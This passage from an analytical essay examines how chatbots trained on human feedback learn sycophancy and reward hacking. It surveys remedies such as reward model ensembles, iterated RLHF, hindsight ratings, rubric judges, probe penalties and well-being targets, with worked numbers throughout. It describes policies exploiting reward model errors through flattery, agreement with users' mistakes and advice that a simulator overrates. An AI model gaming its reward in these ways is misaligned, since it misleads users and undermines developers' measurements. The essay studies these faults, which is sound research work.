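Developers can also train several reward models and trust a score less when the models disagree. They might use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose five models give scores of 9, 2, 1, 2 and 1 to a reply that contains an odd phrase. Optimising against the first model alone would encourage the phrase, but the average score is only 3 and the lowest is 1.

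This fails when the models make the same mistake. If all five give a flattering reply 5 and a candid one 4, flattery has the higher average, the higher minimum and no disagreement to penalise. In general, if each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of *n* models' errors is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance from 1 to 0.6, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5. Reward models trained on the same comparisons will share some errors. If the raters preferred to hear that they were right, every model can learn that preference. The resulting error shifts the models' average, and adding more models does not reduce it.

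Aouad and colleagues cite Coste and others and Eisenstein and others as evidence that reward model ensembles can reduce the effects of overoptimisation. Eisenstein and others conclude in the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* that "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies similar caution to a single reward model. During best-of-N selection, its method subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that is unlike the base model's typical ones. This assumes that the reward model is roughly right about typical replies and makes its worst mistakes on unusual ones. The penalty would correctly lower the score of a reply full of strange repetition, but it would miss a fluent, friendly reply telling the man that he owes his brother nothing, because chatbots write replies like that all the time.

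### Biases that act from the first step

Limiting how far training moves a model from its base model does little to stop it agreeing with users more, because the base model already agrees often. In the loan example, the base model agreed with the man's mistake 40 per cent of the time, and a small reward for agreeing raised this to 64 per cent. The new policy's KL divergence from the base model was only 0.12. Choosing the better of two replies (best-of-2) has a divergence of 0.19, so a limit strict enough to prevent the increase would also rule out best-of-2.

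A quantiliser does no better. With *q* = 0.5, which is very mild selection, the top half of the replies includes every reply that agrees, so agreement rises to 80 per cent. With *q* = 0.01, every reply agrees. The guarantee still holds but gives no protection here, because at this setting any trait found in at least 1 per cent of base replies can become universal without violating it.

The bias also does some harm however weak the optimisation pressure is. When the pressure is already weak, halving it roughly halves both the drift towards agreement and any improvement in accuracy or kindness that the same reward brings. Optimising less hard can therefore limit the total harm, but each improvement still comes with about as much unwanted agreement as before.

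This fits Zhang and colleagues' comparison at equal KL divergence, in which the mix of users still affected endorsement. Staying close to the base model also preserves its existing faults, such as the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found in three small models before preference training.

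## Can the proxy be made harder to exploit?

Developers can also try to correct the score itself. If a reward model mispredicts how people react to flattery, collecting more ratings of flattering replies will help to correct it. If people do like the flattery, those ratings will only confirm the score, and developers will need to measure something other than the immediate reaction.

### New labels for new replies

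Training moves the policy towards replies that raters have rarely seen. In iterated RLHF, developers have people judge the new replies, retrain the reward model on those judgements and optimise the policy again.

Gans's example shows why this should help. Flattering replies make up 2 per cent of the base model's output, so only about 39 in 1,000 randomly drawn pairs compare a flattering reply with a candid or bland one. After optimisation at β = 160, half the replies are flattering and nearly all the rest are candid, so about 500 in 1,000 pairs compare flattery with candour. If raters prefer candour, these comparisons provide plenty of evidence that the reward model's scores for flattery were too high.

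*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tests iterated RLHF in AlpacaFarm, a simulation framework for training on human feedback. Overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the simulation's ground-truth preferences, but each round also brought smaller performance gains. Restarting from the base policy each round was robust, though it limited what optimisation could do. Policies with other starting points often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, so developers should keep the base policy and not rely on later labels to fix the problem.

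Real raters may be less helpful than simulated raters with known preferences, because a chatbot can shape its users' tastes and so influence any new labels they provide.

### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Developers can also look for the reward model's mistakes before the policy learns to exploit them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a separate policy to write replies that one reward model scores high and a second scores low. If a reply full of odd repetition gets 9 from the first model and 2 from the second on the same scale, the method treats the 9 as a probable mistake. The method rewards a low second score, rather than just a gap between the two scores, because a good reply could also get 9 from one model and 6 from the other.

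The method keeps a reply only if the models disagree about it at least 1.96 standard deviations more than they do about ordinary replies. Developers can then retrain the reward model with these as examples of bad replies.

This relies on the second model's scores being right. If it has learned to score criticism too low, it may give a 2 to a candid reply about the man's debt that deserved the first model's 9, and retraining would pass the mistake on to the first model. The search will also miss flattery that both models overrate. People could check a sample of the replies before retraining, which would take little work because the search has already narrowed down which replies to check.

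### Ratings after the consequences

Better predictions don't help when people react well to bad advice. One reason they do is that they usually rate advice before finding out how it turns out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried showing raters the outcome first. Their main test involved shopping:

1. A customer who needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three televisions. The chatbot can see their specifications but the customer can't.
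2. The customer decides whether to buy one.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, including whether the television has the feature.
4. A rater who knows the outcome compares two such episodes, and the choice provides the training signal.

The simulator can work without reading the conversation, so a chatbot gains nothing by giving the customer false hopes.

In training, the language model Llama-3.1-70B acted as both the rater and the simulator. Liang and colleagues measured the real result separately. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked what the customer needed, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scored 0.67.

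A small model trained on immediate ratings got an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its real result was −0.71. Training on ratings given after seeing simulated outcomes lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised the real result to 0.18. The real result was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, so the method did not depend on an excellent simulator.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another small model with 200 people:

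| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. A trial based on users' immediate reactions, like the one OpenAI ran before its GPT-4o update, would have missed the difference.

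The participants were following instructions about what to buy, and the outcome was a simple fact about a product. The outcomes of emotional support are harder to simulate. To simulate the man's next month, a model would have to guess whether his brother will forgive him and what the bank will do. The chatbot couldn't persuade the simulator to predict a better outcome, but it could learn to recommend actions whose results the simulator overestimates. If the simulator wrongly predicts that banks will be patient, telling him to ignore the letter will look like good advice even in hindsight.

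Some consequences also take a long time to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that rating after *N* steps can misjudge the difference between two policies by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. Suppose the man's welfare each day lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, he can accumulate at most 10 points, and a rating after 30 days can be wrong by at most 0.4. If γ is 0.99, so the distant future matters more, the maximum is 100 points and the rating can be wrong by up to 73. A rating made after a month could therefore miss most of what matters about a debt or a growing dependence.

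### Judging by written principles

Developers can replace people's reactions with the judgements of a language model that compares replies using written principles. Anthropic researchers introduced a well-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The principles can favour replies that raters tend to mark down, such as those that correct a mistake the user is attached to.

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, credit Constitutional AI with making models less harmful without making them less helpful. But they argue that a principle asking for courteous and amiable replies still rewards avoiding conflict. For young users, they propose one principle that favours replies that separate feelings from facts, and another that favours replies that help users solve problems themselves. If a teenager writes that everyone at school hates her, a judge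 applying these principles should prefer a reply that asks what happened over one that accepts her conclusion.

Written principles let outsiders see what the developers chose to reward, but they don't guarantee that the judge will apply them well or that the principles themselves are good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' AI-written guide to social harmony rewarded replies that avoided corrections. Jiao and colleagues, who have not tested their principles, acknowledge that these could err the other way, because their ideas of objectivity and useful discomfort come from Western traditions and other cultures may place more value on harmony and validation.

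### A rubric that changes during the conversation

The man may need comfort when he first writes and practical help ten minutes later. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system called CARE that writes a new scoring rubric for each turn of a conversation. The rubric gives separate weights to understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them to act. A language model scores replies against separate criteria for each of these, and the reward is the weighted average of the scores.

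Suppose a comforting reply scores 0.6 for understanding, 0.9 for feelings and 0.3 for action, and a practical reply scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. The weights below come from two of the paper's examples, a parent who blames herself for her son's withdrawal and someone with a leaking pipe:

| Situation | Weights (understanding, feelings, action) | Comforting reply | Practical reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent blaming herself | 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
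| Leaking pipe | 0.30, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The rubric writer is a small language model. It learned first from 1,500 rubrics written by a larger model, then from 2,800 pairs of replies with three human judgements per pair. It earned a higher reward when its rubric scored the preferred reply above the other. On 166 new pairs, its rubrics favoured the preferred reply 59.4 per cent of the time and the other reply 29.1 per cent of the time, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, they favoured the preferred reply about two-thirds of the time, which leaves many errors for a policy to exploit.

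Huang and colleagues put CARE's reward in place of RLVER's and trained the same small model that the RLVER project had used. They compared the result with RLVER and with MICA, another method of empathy training. Three language models judged the conversations in two tests, the Sentient Benchmark and EMPA, which scores support over a whole conversation:

| Test | Training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
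|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient Benchmark | None | 9.1 | 7.6 | 31.9 |
| | RLVER | 46.5 | 53.1 | 65.0 |
| | MICA | 79.0 | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| | CARE | 91.4 | 98.9 | 96.5 |
| EMPA | None | 15.4 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| | RLVER | 26.1 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| | MICA | 52.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 |
| | CARE | 95.8 | 83.5 | 38.4 |

The rubric's changing weights and changing criteria both seem to matter. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, the Sentient Benchmark score fell from 91.4 to 64.2 when all three weights were equal, and to 41.6 when the criteria stayed the same throughout.

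Huang and colleagues also asked 15 people with backgrounds in psychology to choose between replies from the three trained models without knowing which model wrote each one. Leaving out ties, they chose CARE's reply 51.5 per cent of the time, RLVER's 24.6 per cent and MICA's 23.9 per cent. This is better evidence than most empathy projects offer, because people judged replies from a policy that developers had already optimised. It supports the claim that CARE predicts what such readers like, but the readers were not the people in distress and saw only one reply at a time. Nobody checked whether the replies led to better decisions. On average the rubrics also gave little weight to helping people act, which may be what some people in distress need most.

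### Penalising sycophancy directly

If developers know which fault to expect, they can subtract a measure of it from the reward. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic replies from a reward model's activations. These are the thousands of internal numbers the model computes as it processes a reply.

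They used just under 400 examples. On questions with a right answer, they labelled a reply as sycophantic only if it agreed with a user who was wrong, so that the probe wouldn't learn to penalise agreement that the earth is round. The probe classified 94 per cent of test examples correctly. They then used:

new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

and set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward.

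To test this, they had a small chatbot comment on 300 poems, sometimes telling it that the user liked or disliked the poem. They generated up to 32 comments for each request and kept the one with the highest reward. Selecting from more comments made the chosen ones follow the user's opinion more closely with the original reward, but less closely with the penalty. Shapira's penalty only stops agreement from rising above the base model's level, whereas this one can push it lower.

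With a second reward model, selection reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, as Shapira's theorem allows, though the penalty reduced it further.

The researchers used GPT-4 to judge which comments were more positive. In a check on 20 poems, its verdict changed 17.5 per cent of the time when they reversed the order of the comments, and 27.5 per cent of the time when they asked it to reason first. They therefore dropped the reasoning, asked for each verdict in both orders and averaged the answers.

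The experiment put only moderate optimisation pressure on the probe. Best-of-32 sampling has a KL divergence of about 2.5, and the model writing the comments never changed because Papadatos and Freedman did not train a policy against the probe. They note that other researchers have found probes to be brittle. They also left to future work how much a penalty reduces other qualities, such as the comments' usefulness to a poet.

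Jiao and colleagues propose a penalty for emotional mirroring, in which a chatbot reflects the user's mood back at them:

new reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

A model trained on tweets would measure how similar the user's message and the chatbot's reply are in emotional tone. Similarity below 0.3 carries no penalty, so the chatbot has no incentive to adopt a mood opposite to the user's. A similarity of 0.8 carries a penalty of 0.05, and the largest possible penalty is 0.07. In the loan example, agreeing replies scored 0.2 higher than corrections, so this penalty alone would not reverse the preference for agreement.

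Mirroring is also a poor measure of sycophancy. If the man writes in despair about his debt, a cheerful "you don't owe him a penny!" may avoid the penalty because its tone differs from his, while a gentle reply that shares his sadness but tells him to repay the money may be penalised. Jiao and colleagues have not tested the penalty. They plan to have experts rate 500 pairs of replies, then try simulated users and finally adolescents. They also warn that a chatbot trained to be emotionally neutral could respond coldly to someone in serious danger and would need a safety override.

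### Well-being as the target

A more ambitious proposal is to train chatbots for how people's lives go after the conversation. In *Position* (August 2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue that companies should offer at least one widely available mode that optimises for long-term well-being. Users would opt in, and could ask the chatbot to carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

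Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's point of view. The second comes from a model trained to predict how things will turn out from an unfinished conversation. The third compares whole conversations by what followed, and favours those that led to less regret or greater clarity. The first two are learned proxies for well-being. Anderson and colleagues say that researchers would need to validate the features used in the first against outcomes that matter, and that somebody must still specify the long-term goal.

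Measuring the outcome is hard even when the goal is clear. The man's life may improve because of the chatbot, or because his brother rang him. If he had 60 conversations before answering a survey, the survey can't show which of them helped. Suppose a new version of the chatbot raises life satisfaction by 0.1 on a ten-point scale, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 2. An experiment would need about 6,300 answers per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If one user in five replied, the developer would have to contact more than 31,000 people per version.

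The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. For example, people whose lives have got much worse may be less likely to answer the survey than people who love the chatbot. Self-reports are still reactions, so a system could raise the scores by lowering people's expectations or making them more dependent. Asking later helps capture consequences that people notice, but it doesn't correct for changes in the standards they use to judge their lives.

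Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up surveys can be sparse, biased and intrusive, but reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking how. They would use voluntary surveys for evaluation first, and for training only after validating them. This order is sensible because an occasional measurement can reveal a harmful change even if it is too noisy to guide each step of training.

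Anderson and colleagues also recommend measuring outcomes specific to the user's decision, because changes in these may be easier to detect. For example, about 400 answers per version would be enough to detect a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share of people who open their bank letters. But such a measure covers only part of the user's welfare and leaves out everyone else's, so they also want limits on harm to other people.

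The hardest objection to answer is paternalism. Making the mode optional helps, but the people who most need a challenge may be the least likely to choose it. Anderson and colleagues also admit that how a company presents the choice can still steer users.

### Is every judge another proxy?

Most of these remedies add another learned model, such as a rubric writer, an outcome simulator or a sycophancy probe. Each makes mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit, and any further model added to check it would seem to have the same weakness.

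Proxies that make different mistakes can be used to check one another. Suppose two judges each accept 10 per cent of bad replies. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of bad replies get past both, but if they make the same mistakes, the second judge adds nothing. Even when their mistakes are unrelated, someone who draws 100 bad replies has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that both judges accept, and training against both would make such replies more common. Ensembles of reward models have the same limit. A judge that isn't used in training is a better check, because the policy has had no chance to adapt to its mistakes, but developers who keep choosing whichever version it scores highest will gradually optimise against it too.

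The CARE results give this reply some support. AI judges from three companies and human judges all ranked CARE first. The size of the improvement is much less certain, since CARE's lead over MICA on EMPA was 55 points with Gemini as the judge and 13 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 gave the untrained model a higher score than the other two AI judges did, so harsher marking alone doesn't explain the smaller lead. CARE's best EMPA result came with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, and a related DeepSeek model had scored replies during training. The policy may have learned what DeepSeek models in particular reward, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

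Agreement between language models can also mislead. All three model judges scored MICA 18 to 32 points above RLVER on the Sentient Benchmark, yet people chose the two models' replies about equally often. This may be because people saw single replies while the judges saw whole conversations. In the *Echo-N1* project, though, leading models from three companies all mistook most of the policy's strange messages for human writing, while people could easily tell they weren't. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they probably share more mistakes than one would expect.

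Developers can end the regress by checking a proxy against something other than a model's opinion. Whether a television has 8K resolution and whether the man opened his letter are facts that don't depend on how a judge reads the conversation. A developer needs such facts for only a sample of users, but has to collect them again after each round of training. Developers can't look up whether someone felt comforted, so the best check is to ask the person, ideally more than once. When a moral verdict is contested, even asking people won't settle who was right.
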